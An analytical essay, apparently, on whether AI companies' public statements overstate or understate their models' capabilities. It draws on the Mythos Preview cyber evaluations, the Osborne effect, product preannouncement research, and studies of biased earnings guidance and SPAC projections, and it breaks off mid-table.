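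Anthropic made one immediate commitment, to give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, notes that the limits on progress instead depended on the whole industry acting together. A company can profit from slowing down with its rivals even when slowing down alone would ruin it. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on training new models, mainly to stop customers from leaving for one another. A company that stops alone saves $20 billion but might lose customers worth $50 billion. If all four stop, each saves $20 billion and keeps its customers, and whoever is ahead stays ahead.

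Several critics thought the real attraction of a slowdown was commercial. Karpf argued that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and already did much of the testing it wanted to make compulsory. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that a race to build ever bigger models "may not be the best sales pitch". The companies had also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called that request "a ruse". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a suit, filed by 21 September, claiming that the four had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser,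 told the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

The critics are right that a company gives up little by calling for a joint slowdown, so the call is weak evidence of fear. It is also ambiguous evidence about capability. A company with a frighteningly good unreleased model might want everyone to slow down, but so might one that wants a better explanation for delaying a disappointing model.

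### The claim about Claude Mythos Preview

One of Anthropic's claims about hacking ability is easier to judge, because outsiders could test it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and, under a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic said the model was a "leap" both in finding software flaws and in turning known flaws into working attacks.

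The restriction had a cost, though perhaps a modest one. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage, less than 1% of its revenue in that quarter. It also gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model during the nine weeks before it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. In return it got an enormous amount of publicity. An expert quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, said the announcement "smells overhyped", since outsiders couldn't evaluate the model for themselves. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours and had made an alarmed video about Mythos, later put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

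The UK government's AI Security Institute did get access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" from earlier ones and reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn, a journalist who covered the tests, stressed that although the model could attack vulnerable networks, the researchers couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

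Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and treated the two abilities separately. To measure how well models exploit flaws, the researchers combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted each model's score against time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

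Some people had compared the two models and seen little difference. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Both models were also already close to the maximum score on several older benchmarks, so those tests couldn't separate them. The index does include some of Anthropic's own results, but much of the jump came from tests that other organisations designed, including the AI Security Institute.

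The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may explain much of this increase, but the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, partly through free usage provided by Anthropic. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities.

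Reports from users were also mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human security researchers. But in curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws was unclear, although Mythos Preview seemed better at judging which flaws were serious and raised fewer false alarms, which saves people time.

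A forecaster who dismissed the announcement as marketing and followed the old trend would have expected this level of skill at exploiting flaws in about November 2026, seven months too late. A forecaster who believed all of it would have been right about exploiting flaws, but might have expected Mythos to find far more flaws in curl than it did.

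## The case that developers say less than they know: the Osborne effect and secrecy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale. Companies can also keep quiet about what they have built or expect to build, and a forecaster who relies on their statements will then underestimate how fast AI will improve. One commercial reason for keeping quiet is the Osborne effect, the loss of current sales when customers wait for an announced successor.

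### What happened to Osborne Computer

Adam Osborne launched the Osborne 1 in 1981. It weighed 26 pounds and had a five-inch screen, but it was portable, and its $1,795 price included about $1,500 worth of software. *The Rise and Fall of the Osborne Computer Corporation* (Fischer, 2015) reports that sales peaked at 10,000 a month.

By early 1983 the company had a better machine, the Executive, nearly ready. Journalists, including Ahl (1984, *Osborne Computer Corporation*), saw it in locked hotel rooms after agreeing to print nothing until mid-April. As far as Ahl knew, they all kept their word, but dealers heard about the Executive anyway and cancelled their orders for the Osborne 1. "We had an April with no income," Adam Osborne told The Wall Street Journal that summer, as quoted by Technologizer (2011). In July the company cut the price of the Osborne 1 from $1,995 to $1,295, and in September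 it filed for bankruptcy, owing $45 million.

Adam Osborne took the explanation back in a 1984 memoir, where he claimed that he had been fibbing about April to cover up deeper problems. He also pointed out that the Executive had shipped about three weeks after its announcement on 17 April, which left customers little time to wait. But The Wall Street Journal had reported in January that new machines were on the way, so dealers had been in doubt for about four months.

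The bankruptcy has several other explanations. In May 1982 Kaypro had launched a similar computer with a bigger screen and better disk drives, and buyers were moving to machines that could run IBM software. Osborne had already lost $1 million in the year to November 1982. A former employee told Technologizer that the company was always short of cash because it ordered more parts each month than its income could cover. The Register (2005) reports a story from a repairman, Charles Eicher, that Osborne spent $2 million rebuilding the old model to use up $150,000 of leftover circuit boards.

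Osborne's early announcement probably hurt sales badly for a few months, though a company with more cash and a more competitive product would probably have survived it. Fischer's conclusion that the Osborne effect "did not actually happen" therefore seems too strong. Ahl reported the cancelled orders within months, and Kaypro Journal reproduces a 1983 press report in which an analyst called the announcement a "textbook mistake", though the analyst also blamed competition from Kaypro. According to one of the investors, the company's auditors made it set money aside for losses from the announcement. Adam Osborne's denial came later, in a book that put much of the blame on the banks.

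John Dvorak, who co-wrote the memoir, thinks the legend began with the computer company North Star. Around 1978 it announced a disk controller with twice the capacity of its existing one, at the same price, before it had any to ship. Sales of the old controller stopped and North Star nearly went broke. Dvorak told The Register that the story became "essentially an urban legend" used to scare new marketing people. Even an exaggerated legend can make companies cautious, so historians' doubts about the original case aren't enough reason for forecasters to ignore the Osborne effect.

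### When a buyer should wait

Some invented numbers show when an announcement costs sales. Suppose that a device gives its owner $100 of value a month for 24 months. A successor at the same price will come out in 6 months and add Δ dollars of value a month. The buyer will buy only one of them and will have no use for either after month 24. Waiting means losing six months of value in return for 18 better months, so it pays only if

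Δ × 18 > 100 × 6

which means that the successor must add more than about $33 a month.

Whether buyers should wait depends on the successor's release date. A successor three months away needs to add only about $14 a month to make waiting worthwhile, while one a year away needs to add $100. A company that has to mention its next product can therefore protect its present sales by giving a later date than it expects. Buyers also allow for delays. If a successor adds $50 a month, they should wait six months for it but not twelve. A company that usually runs six months late can therefore say "six months" without losing many sales, because buyers will expect to wait twelve.

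The seller can also cut the price. If the successor adds $50 a month, waiting is worth 150 × 18 = $2,700 and buying now is worth 100 × 24 = $2,400, so a discount of more than $300 would persuade the buyer to buy now.

Announcements can also lose customers who don't want to wait. *New Product Preannouncement* (Rao and Turut, 2019) builds on experiments showing that people judge the products on sale against any product they have heard about, including one they can't yet buy. In its model, an announcement makes current products look worse by comparison, and the firm with the lower-quality product can lose so much that it would do better to stay silent. For example, someone who had heard about the Executive might have noticed how small the Osborne 1's screen was and bought a Kaypro instead of waiting.

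If this applies to AI, a developer whose current model is behind its rivals' should be especially reluctant to talk about its next one. The sales-talk view predicts the opposite, because a company that is behind has the most to gain from drawing attention to future models. Rao and Turut's result comes from a mathematical model, and nobody seems to have checked which prediction fits AI companies better.

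### Subscriptions, tokens and contracts

AI developers mostly don't sell their models the way companies sell computers. A monthly subscriber who signs up today will get the new model when it comes out, so waiting only means going without the current one. In the example, the subscriber gets $100 a month for six months and then the full $100 + Δ, which beats waiting however good the successor is. Announcing a successor therefore loses developers few sales, and may even persuade someone who is thinking of cancelling to stay. In February 2025 Altman published a roadmap that put GPT-4.5 weeks away and GPT-5 months away, which would have been risky for a computer seller like Adam Osborne. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

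Annual plans are different if the better model might come from a rival. If a subscription costs $200 a year or $20 a month, someone who pays monthly for six months and then moves to a rival at the same price will spend $240 over the year. Paying monthly is worth it if the rival's new model is worth at least $40 more over the second six months, or about $7 a month.

Customers who pay by the token can usually switch models easily, so they have no reason to wait for a better one, but they might wait for a cheaper one. For example, a company whose old records would cost $30,000 to summarize today and $10,000 in six months should wait unless having the summaries sooner is worth more than about $3,300 a month. This gives developers a reason to keep quiet about planned price cuts, though most customers need their answers right away.

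The Osborne effect is most likely when a customer has to spend a lot of its own money building around a model. For example, a company might be considering spending $300,000 to adapt its software to today's model, which would then save it $40,000 a month. If a model six months away will make that work unnecessary, the project will have saved only $240,000 by then, a net loss of $60,000, so the company should wait. The project breaks even after 300,000 / 40,000 = 7.5 months, so the company should go ahead if the new model is further away than that.

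Here is how the result changes if we alter the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Gain from building now instead of waiting |
|---|---|
| New model arrives in 6 months and makes the work unnecessary | −$60,000 |
| New model arrives in 9 months | $60,000 |
| Work takes 2 months before any savings begin | −$140,000 |
| Developer cuts the cost of the project by $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Half the work would be necessary with the new model too | $90,000 |
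| Only a 50% chance that the new model arrives on time | $90,000 |

The last row assumes that if the new model doesn't arrive on time, the company that waited will give up and start the same project, having lost six months of savings worth $240,000. If p is the probability that the model arrives on time, building now is better when

240,000 × (1 − p) > 60,000 × p

or when p is below 80%. Few customers should be that sure of an AI company's date, especially if they have heard it miss dates before. An announcement has to be believable to cause an Osborne effect, so a company with a good record has more reason to keep quiet than a company with a bad one.

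Committed spending usually pushes developers towards bolder statements. Suppose a business spends $100,000 a month on tokens, and the developer offers 20% off if it commits for two years. The discount is worth $480,000. But if a rival releases a model in six months that would be worth an extra $30,000 a month to the business, missing out on it for the remaining 18 months would cost $540,000, so the business shouldn't sign. If the same discount came with a one-year contract, the business would save $240,000 and give up $180,000, so it should sign. The developer's own new models don't cause this problem if the customer can spend the commitment on any of them. A salesperson who wants a two-year commitment therefore has a strong incentive to say the company's next models will be excellent.

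There is little direct evidence that customers postponed AI purchases or shortened their contracts in 2025 and 2026. Many of Anthropic's customers avoid long contracts, perhaps because they think a competitor might soon have a better model, or perhaps because they don't know how much AI they will need. OpenAI's annualised revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026, but Forlini linked this to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, which customers could already use, so the stall is weak evidence that they were waiting for a better model.

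The Osborne effect also matters less when a company can't meet demand. Nvidia announces its chips years ahead, and in March 2025 Jensen Huang joked that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation. The joke posed little risk to Nvidia's sales because customers were buying chips as fast as it could supply them. An AI developer short of computing power is in much the same position, because if some customers wait for the next model, it can serve others.

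### Announcing early to hold off a rival

A company with nothing to sell yet in a market has a reason to announce its product early, so that customers wait for it instead of buying from someone else. Apple showed the iPhone in January 2007, more than five months before it went on sale, and had no existing phone whose sales the announcement could hurt. OpenAI likewise had no older video product when it showed Sora, months before customers could use it. It did so on the same day that Google announced Gemini 1.5, though we can only guess whether it chose the day to upstage Google.

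*Strategic Preannouncements of Innovations*, by Bao, Dawid and Tellis, reports that 51% of marketing managers in a 1988 survey by Eliashberg and Robertson said their companies had announced products early. Eliashberg and Robertson found that firms were more likely to do this if they lacked a dominant position or if their customers found it costly to switch suppliers. The first result makes sense because a larger firm loses more of its own sales when customers wait for a new product. If 100 customers wait, a firm with 60% of the market loses about 60 sales and a firm with 5% loses about 5. By this reasoning, Musk's xAI should talk about the future more boldly than OpenAI, which has far more users. Musk does, but he also made bold forecasts at Tesla, so temperament may be a better explanation.

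The US Department of Justice accused IBM of trying to hurt competitors by announcing its System/360 computers in the 1960s, long before customers could have them. IBM's defenders replied that a firm would have little to gain from lying because customers would punish it for broken promises. The government dropped the case in 1982.

Vaporware is a product that is announced but arrives very late or never. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) models whether buyers can learn anything from announcements that cost nothing to make. In the model, a firm knows whether the product it is developing will be good or mediocre. Buyers don't know, and can either buy an older product from another seller now or wait. The firm wants them to wait whether its product will be good or mediocre. If they deal with each other only once, the firm will always claim that its product is good, and buyers will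 ignore the claim.

The outcome is different if the firm will launch another product later, because buyers will remember whether it told the truth. Firms in the model differ in how often their research succeeds. A good reputation is worth most to firms that are likely to have a good product next time, so the more innovative firms admit when a product is mediocre and the less innovative ones bluff. Buyers can't tell which kind of firm they are dealing with, but they still learn something from its claims.

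To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that half of firms succeed 70% of the time and the other half 30%, so that 50% of products are good overall. The better firms announce a good product only when they have one, and the worse firms always announce one. Then 85% of firms announce a good product (35% from the better half and 50% from the worse half), and 50% have one. An announcement is therefore true 50/85 = 59% of the time, so it should raise a buyer's estimate slightly, from 50% to 59%.

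AI developers release new models every few months, so the reputation argument should apply fairly well to what they say about their next model. It applies less well to a forecast of AGI in 2030, because by the time anyone can check, the company may have raised all the money it needs, or the speaker may have left. Still, broken promises do seem to hurt chief executives. Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *The Power and Peril of CEO Promises* reports that each additional promise a chief executive broke or delivered late was associated with about 22% higher odds of being forced out. Founders who control their companies face less of this risk.

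Early announcements influence buyers most in markets with network effects, where a product is worth more to each person when others use it too. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) explain this in *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* with two buyers who arrive in turn. Suppose using the same product as the other buyer is worth $30, and a new product is $20 better than the old one. If the first buyer takes the old product, the second will too. But if an announcement persuades the first to wait, both will end up with the new one. There is some evidence for this from the late 1990s, when the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, slowed the adoption of DVDs.

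Chatbots have weaker network effects than disc players, since a user doesn't need friends to use the same one. The tools that software companies build on are more like disc players, because other companies then write add-ons and train staff for the same tools. By promising a better model soon, a developer that is behind could persuade software companies to hold off on adopting a rival's tools.

### Secrecy

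Companies also withhold information to keep it from competitors. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid the full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method. Even an announcement without technical details shows competitors that an approach works and is worth trying.

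Another reason for silence, according to Bao and colleagues, is that competitors can learn from the public's reaction to an announcement. When Apple announced the Newton, a handheld computer, in the early 1990s, it exaggerated how well the device could read handwriting. The press coverage showed that people cared more about wireless communication, so Apple relabelled the Newton a "communications assistant" before it went on sale. Any competitor could have read the same coverage. In Bao and colleagues' model of two equally capable firms, if only one announces its product, the silent firm ends up better placed in the market and makes more money.

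A new model can exist for months before the public hears much about it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT with an older model. In January 2023, amid wild rumours about GPT-4, Altman said that people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be". GPT-4 turned out to be much better than the model then in ChatGPT. A forecaster who took Altman's remark as a hint about GPT-4's capability would have underestimated it, whereas critics usually worry that developers' statements lead to overestimates.

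OpenAI was also negotiating a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft that month, when we would expect Altman to be most bullish if his public statements were sales talk. But Microsoft was already building GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, so it didn't need an interview to learn what the model could do. Some of the rumours were also absurd, such as the claim that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so Altman may just have been correcting them.

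Developers may also say less to avoid regulation. After the US government's two interventions in the summer of 2026, a company could reasonably worry that describing a model as dangerous would lead to a third. Suppose that a new model will earn $1 billion a month, and that a frank statement about its hacking ability raises the chance of a two-month delay by 10 percentage points. The statement has an expected cost of 0.1 × 2 × $1 billion = $200 million. A company might still make the statement because it thinks the public should know, or because it would look worse if the information leaked.

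Governments sometimes want developers to stay quiet too. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they responded with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

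The companies gave up valuable publicity by restricting the weaknesses instead of publishing them. Forecasters now know from the statement that AI has found something in cryptography that its developers consider too sensitive to publish, but not whether it affects a system that millions of people rely on. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, which would be true of either a minor attack or a serious one that still needs years of work. Outside evaluators can sometimes see more than the public, though METR, for example, has had to redact some of the evidence behind its conclusions.

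Secrecy probably makes forecasts wrong by months, not years. If a company always holds back its best model for four months, and outsiders extrapolate perfectly from the models they can see, their forecasts will be four months late for both 2027 and 2035. The error from exaggeration can grow as forecasts look further ahead. A company that publicly halves its real estimates of how long developments will take will be six months early about something a year away and five years early about something ten years away. So if a company is both secretive and boastful, its statements about the next few months could be too cautious while its statements about the next decade are far too bold.

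### Can a company in a race afford to keep quiet?

The main objection to this case is that AI developers are competing too hard for money and attention to hold anything back. A company that hides a strong model will lose customers, recruits and investors to one that doesn't. The companies could avoid this by all staying quiet, but they would have to trust one another, and developers such as DeepSeek would have no reason to join.

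A company can have a much stronger model than the public has seen without trying to hide it, because its best model may be too slow or expensive to offer to millions of people until better chips arrive. A mediocre release therefore isn't good evidence that the company has nothing better. Sceptics treated it as such evidence in early 2025, when Anthropic was predicting powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 and was rumoured to have alarmingly good reasoning models. That February it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was excellent at programming but not obviously ahead of its rivals in reasoning, and the sceptics asked why Anthropic wasn't selling something much better if it had it.

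Research on stock prices gives the objection some support, because investors seem to reward companies that give evidence or specific details about new products. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that share prices rose when companies backed up an early announcement with evidence, and that investors ignored bluffs. In a sample of software and hardware announcements, Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) found short-term gains only for companies that gave specific information about the product, with larger gains for more credible companies. Companies that kept the market up to date on their progress also did well in the longer run.

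Mishra, Atav and Dalman (2020), in *Do buzz and evidence really matter in product preannouncements?*, studied 219 announcements reported in The Wall Street Journal between 2005 and 2015. Investors responded better to announcements with evidence alone than to those with buzz alone or with both. So an AI developer that can demonstrate a strong unreleased model can expect a better response from investors than one that has only enthusiasm to offer.

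These studies measure what investors thought at the time, and investors can be wrong. AMA's *Scholarly Insights* (2017), three marketing researchers' summary of their study of the US car industry, reports that car models with positive stock market reactions later won about the same market share as those with negative ones. Chevrolet's SSR, a convertible pickup truck, got a positive reaction and lasted only three years. Reactions were a useful guide only under certain conditions, such as when the company gave detailed and truthful information or the product was a small improvement on an existing one. Many AI forecasts meet neither condition because they are vague and concern something radically new.

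The objection is strongest against the idea that a company could hide a lead of a year or more, because researchers take what they know with them when they change companies, and competitors working on the same problems tend to find the same answers. A company that is doing well, at least, seems able to afford a shorter period of secrecy. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the quarter when it was holding Mythos-class models back from general sale.

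## What earnings guidance shows about biased forecasts

AI developers have reasons both to exaggerate and to hold back, and too few of their forecasts have come due to show whether they tend to be too high or too low. Listed companies have the same mixed motives when they forecast their own profits, and the evidence on their forecasts is much better. Guidance, a listed company's forecast of its own results, usually gives a figure for earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) in a particular quarter or year, and the company later reports the actual figure. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of forecasts with the results, and check whether the bias depends on how far ahead a company is looking and who its audience is.

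### The walk-down

Much of the early evidence is about analysts at banks and brokers, who forecast companies' earnings for investors. The companies' managers influence these forecasts by choosing what to tell analysts and when. Investors compare a company's reported results with the analysts' latest forecasts.

Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.06 a share this year, while its managers privately expect $1.00. The managers hint that the forecasts are too high, and the analysts cut them to $1.03, then $1.00, and finally $0.99 just before the results. The company reports $1.00, and investors are pleased that it beat the latest forecast by a cent, even though earnings were about 6% below the first one.

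Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, looked for this pattern in forecasts for US companies from 1984 to 2001. They sorted analysts' annual forecasts into 30-day blocks before each announcement, subtracted the median forecast in each block from actual earnings, and divided by the share price to compare companies of different sizes. In every period, the typical forecast started too high and came down. Until 1991 it was still too high when the results came out. From 1992 it ended about a cent a share too low, and by the late 1990s it was already too low three months before the announcement.

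A one-cent difference matters because investors punish companies for narrowly missing forecasts. Studies that Richardson and colleagues cite found that share prices fall further after a miss than they rise after a beat of the same size. Companies that beat the latest forecast also get a higher share price, even if they had talked that forecast down.

Changes in how companies paid managers, and in when managers could sell shares, help to explain why this started in the 1990s. By 1994 stock options, which are worth more when the share price is higher, made up almost half of chief executives' pay. In 1991 US regulators effectively dropped a rule that had made managers wait six months before selling shares they had bought with options. Many companies also banned managers from trading in the weeks before results, so managers did most of their selling just afterwards. Managers who wanted to sell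 now cared most about the share price in the days after an announcement.

If this explanation is right, the walk-down should be strongest when managers are about to sell shares, and Richardson and colleagues found that it was. At an otherwise average company, analysts' final forecasts were too low 66% of the time if insiders were net sellers after the results, and 54% of the time if they weren't. Final forecasts were also more often too low at companies about to issue new shares.

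Analysts' forecasts switched from too high to too low 27% of the time with insider selling and 21% of the time without it. Managers might sell more shares after unexpectedly good results, which could explain why the later forecasts looked too low, but not why forecasts earlier in the same quarter were too high. Richardson and colleagues couldn't observe what managers told analysts, so the managers' role in the switch is still an inference.

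### What companies forecast themselves

In 2000 US regulators stopped companies from giving analysts information privately, so managers who wanted to influence forecasts had to do it in public. Most now give a range, such as $0.95 to $1.05 a share. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2013), in *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers' expectations?*, found that the midpoint is usually not what managers really expect. In their sample of forecasts of quarterly earnings from 1996 to 2010, earnings came in above the top of the range 41% of the time, exactly at the top 16% of the time and below the top 42% of the time. A forecaster who saw a range of $0.95 to $1.05 should therefore have expected about $1.05.

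Ciconte and colleagues concluded that managers put their true expectation near the top of their guidance range. This assumes that managers are right on average and don't adjust the accounts to beat their own forecasts. To check for such adjustments, the researchers compared a company's first and last ranges for the same quarter. The last range was more pessimistic, which adjusted accounts can't explain because both ranges forecast the same reported earnings. They also found that the practice had grown, with earnings typically landing at the midpoint of the range in 1996–2001 and at the top in 2002–2010.

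Companies sometimes guide too high. Another group of researchers estimated what the average shareholder had paid for each company's shares and compared it with the current price. Among the fifth of companies whose shareholders had done worst, earnings guidance was too high by an average of 1.16% of the share price, which is 23% of earnings for a company whose share price is 20 times its earnings per share. Among the fifth whose shareholders had done best, guidance was about right.

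Managers of companies with disappointed shareholders had a reason to give optimistic guidance, since they were more likely to lose their jobs. Those whose guidance followed the pattern were less likely to be dismissed and were better paid. The optimism also helped share prices for a while. In the three days around the guidance, shares in the companies with the biggest losses did 1.21 percentage points better than shares in those with the biggest gains. When the companies reported their actual earnings, the first group did 0.96 points worse.

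Companies now issue nearly 90% of their earnings forecasts alongside their latest results, so current news also affects guidance. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The association between current earnings surprises and the ex post bias*, studied 29,559 such forecasts of annual earnings, made by 1,927 companies between 2001 and 2019. Companies that had just missed expectations tended to forecast too high, and companies that had just beaten them by more than two cents a share tended to forecast too low. Forecasts were twice as likely to be biased in the opposite direction from the current news as in the same direction.

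Managers could be doing this sincerely. A manager who thinks a bad quarter was a fluke will expect a recovery, and will be too optimistic if the problem lasts. But the bias was larger when fewer analysts followed the company, when the risk of a lawsuit was lower, when the forecast was for a more distant period and when managers had more reason to worry about their careers. Baginski and colleagues think the bias is partly deliberate, though they accept that such data can't prove intent.

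Waseda University reports a similar pattern among 3,273 listed Japanese companies over 12 years. Companies that had missed their earnings targets often set over-optimistic new ones, and missed about 65% of those. Their share prices still rose at first.

A forecaster should check what else a company announced on the day it made a forecast. If an AI developer releases a disappointing model and announces an exciting date for a future capability at the same time, the date is more likely to be too early than if the developer had announced it alone.

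### Telling analysts one thing and the public another

A manager may also have reason to bias two forecasts in opposite directions. Versano and Trueman (2013), in *Expectations Management*, show this with a mathematical model. A company's earnings depend partly on its lasting quality and partly on temporary market conditions, and investors use the analyst's forecast to judge the conditions. If a company earns $100 million, investors who think good conditions added $10 million will put its normal earnings at $90 million, while investors who think bad conditions cost it $10 million will put them at $110 million. The manager therefore wants the analyst's forecast to be low, and privately hints at low earnings. But investors who suspect this will discount the low forecast, so the manager also publishes a forecast that is too high, to make it look as if there was no such hint.

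Ciconte and colleagues' evidence doesn't fit the model well. Public forecasts became more pessimistic after private hints were made illegal, when the model would lead us to expect little bias. The model is still a useful warning about AI developers, which can brief investors, officials and journalists separately. A developer may make a public statement partly to cover for a private one, and an outsider who sees only the public statement can't tell from it which way it is biased.

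### Forecasts that take years to check

Guidance for the next quarter is cautious partly because everyone will soon know if it was wrong. Managers sometimes also forecast earnings growth over the next three to five years, and these forecasts are much too high. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings*, a preliminary draft by Koo and Yeung, covers such forecasts made by US listed companies between 2001 and 2009. The average forecast was 15% a year, and the average result was 3%. Over five years, 15% annual growth doubles earnings, while 3% raises them by only 16%.

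Koo and Yeung found that forecasts above what analysts already expected contained no new information about actual growth. Forecasts below analysts' expectations did, although they were also too high. But *The issuance and informativeness of management long-term earnings growth forecasts* (2018) reports that forecasts in both directions contain information, and more of it when a company faces strong competition and close monitoring by investors. If only bad news is informative, a forecaster should give the most weight to an AI developer's statements that something will take longer than outsiders expect. That rule can fail, as it would have with Altman's discouraging remark about GPT-4.

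The boldest forecasts come from companies that listed by merging with a SPAC, or special purpose acquisition company, a shell that sells shares to the public before it has a business and then merges with a private company. The organisers typically own a fifth of the SPAC, but their stake pays off only if a merger goes through. The other shareholders vote on the deal, and each can ask for their money back. The organisers and the private company therefore both want projections that will keep those shareholders in. US law also seemed to protect projections made in a merger from lawsuits, but not those made in an ordinary listing. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026), a 2024 reform removed the difference.

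Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, gathered projections from about twenty years of SPAC mergers. About 80% of the mergers came with at least one projection, and on average they looked nearly four years ahead. Where enough time had passed to check, companies had met only 35% of their revenue projections. The average company projected revenue growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently listed in the ordinary way grew by an average of 41%. The average five-year projection would have put a company ahead of 97% of those ordinarily listed companies.

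The projections were less accurate further into the future. The online appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* shows that companies met 42% of 102 one-year forecasts but only 21% of 39 two-year forecasts. The median one-year forecast was about right, but the average was poor because a minority of companies fell far short.

In the year after the merger, only 38% of the same companies gave any guidance, and it extended an average of 0.61 years ahead, about as far as other listed companies' guidance. Their businesses can't have become so much harder to predict within a few months. Before the merger they had to persuade shareholders to stay in, and afterwards shareholders would check their results every quarter. This is the best evidence that the audience affects what companies forecast, because it compares the same companies before and after the merger.

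### Start-ups and small firms

Private start-ups looking for investment are more like AI developers were before any of them went public. In *Biases in Multi-Year Management Financial Forecasts* (2007), Armstrong, Dávila, Foster and Hand found that these start-ups' revenue forecasts were slightly too low one year ahead and far too high five years ahead. Their profit forecasts were too high at every horizon, including one year, because they also underestimated their first-year costs. IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias* gives the overestimates as 35% at one year, 67% at three years and 122% at five.

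Forecast errors varied widely by type of business. Biotechnology companies overestimated their revenue by 49% at one year and 305% at five. Retailers underestimated theirs by 41% at one year and overestimated it by 3% at five. IESE Insight suggests that managers are more likely to exaggerate when a company's assets, such as patents and research, are hard for outsiders to value. In this respect, AI developers are more like biotechnology companies than retailers.

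These numbers are uncertain. Koo and Yeung point out that the database didn't include the start-ups' actual earnings, so Armstrong and colleagues had to estimate them, and the estimates got less reliable further ahead. Other studies found different results for the first year. UNSW BusinessThink's *How investors and entrepreneurs can successfully play the forecasting game* reports that entrepreneurs' revenue forecasts to their investors were about 22% higher than the revenue they achieved in the next year. Chief executives who had founded the company were less optimistic than those who joined later. Mokwa and Sievers (2012), in *Biases in Management Forecasts of Venture-Backed Start-Ups*, found that German start-ups greatly overestimated both their revenue and their costs. So it isn't clear that start-ups are cautious even about the near future.

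Businesses are too optimistic even when they have nobody to impress. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, worked with a US payments company to survey more than 6,000 firms, most of them small, between 2019 and 2024. They asked owners to predict the revenue they would receive through the company over the next three months, and checked the answers against its records. The forecasts were private but still 16% too high on average, and only 18% were within 10% of actual revenue.

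Bloom and colleagues offered some owners up to $400 for an accurate forecast. The largest reward cut the average bias by about three quarters, which suggests that the owners partly knew they were being optimistic. Individual forecasts became only slightly more accurate, and the improvement had disappeared by the next survey. Bloom and colleagues suggest that some owners stay optimistic on purpose, to motivate themselves, their staff or their investors.

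This makes it harder to separate commercial bias from sincere optimism. If a chief executive would replace an optimistic date with a later one when rewarded for accuracy, the first date wasn't quite a sincere belief, but it might not have been a sales pitch either.

### Why the bias changes direction

The small firms in Bloom and colleagues' survey were too optimistic about the next three months, so a short horizon isn't enough to make people cautious. How much the speaker loses by being wrong seems to matter more, and horizon matters because a speaker usually loses less by missing a distant forecast.

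In this invented example, a manager thinks next year's earnings are equally likely to be $0.98, $0.99, $1.00, $1.01 or $1.02 a share. Investors like high forecasts, so each cent the manager forecasts above $0.98 is worth $5 million to the company. If earnings fall short of the forecast, the company pays a penalty. The table shows the expected gain from each forecast for penalties of $50 million and $5 million.

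| Forecast | Chance of a miss | Gain if a miss costs $50m | Gain if a miss costs $5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.98 | 0% | $0m | $0m |
| $0.99 | 20% | −$5m | $4m |
| $1.00 | 40% | −$10m | $8m |
| $1.01 | 60% | −$15m | $12m |
| $1.02 | 80% | −$20m | $16m |

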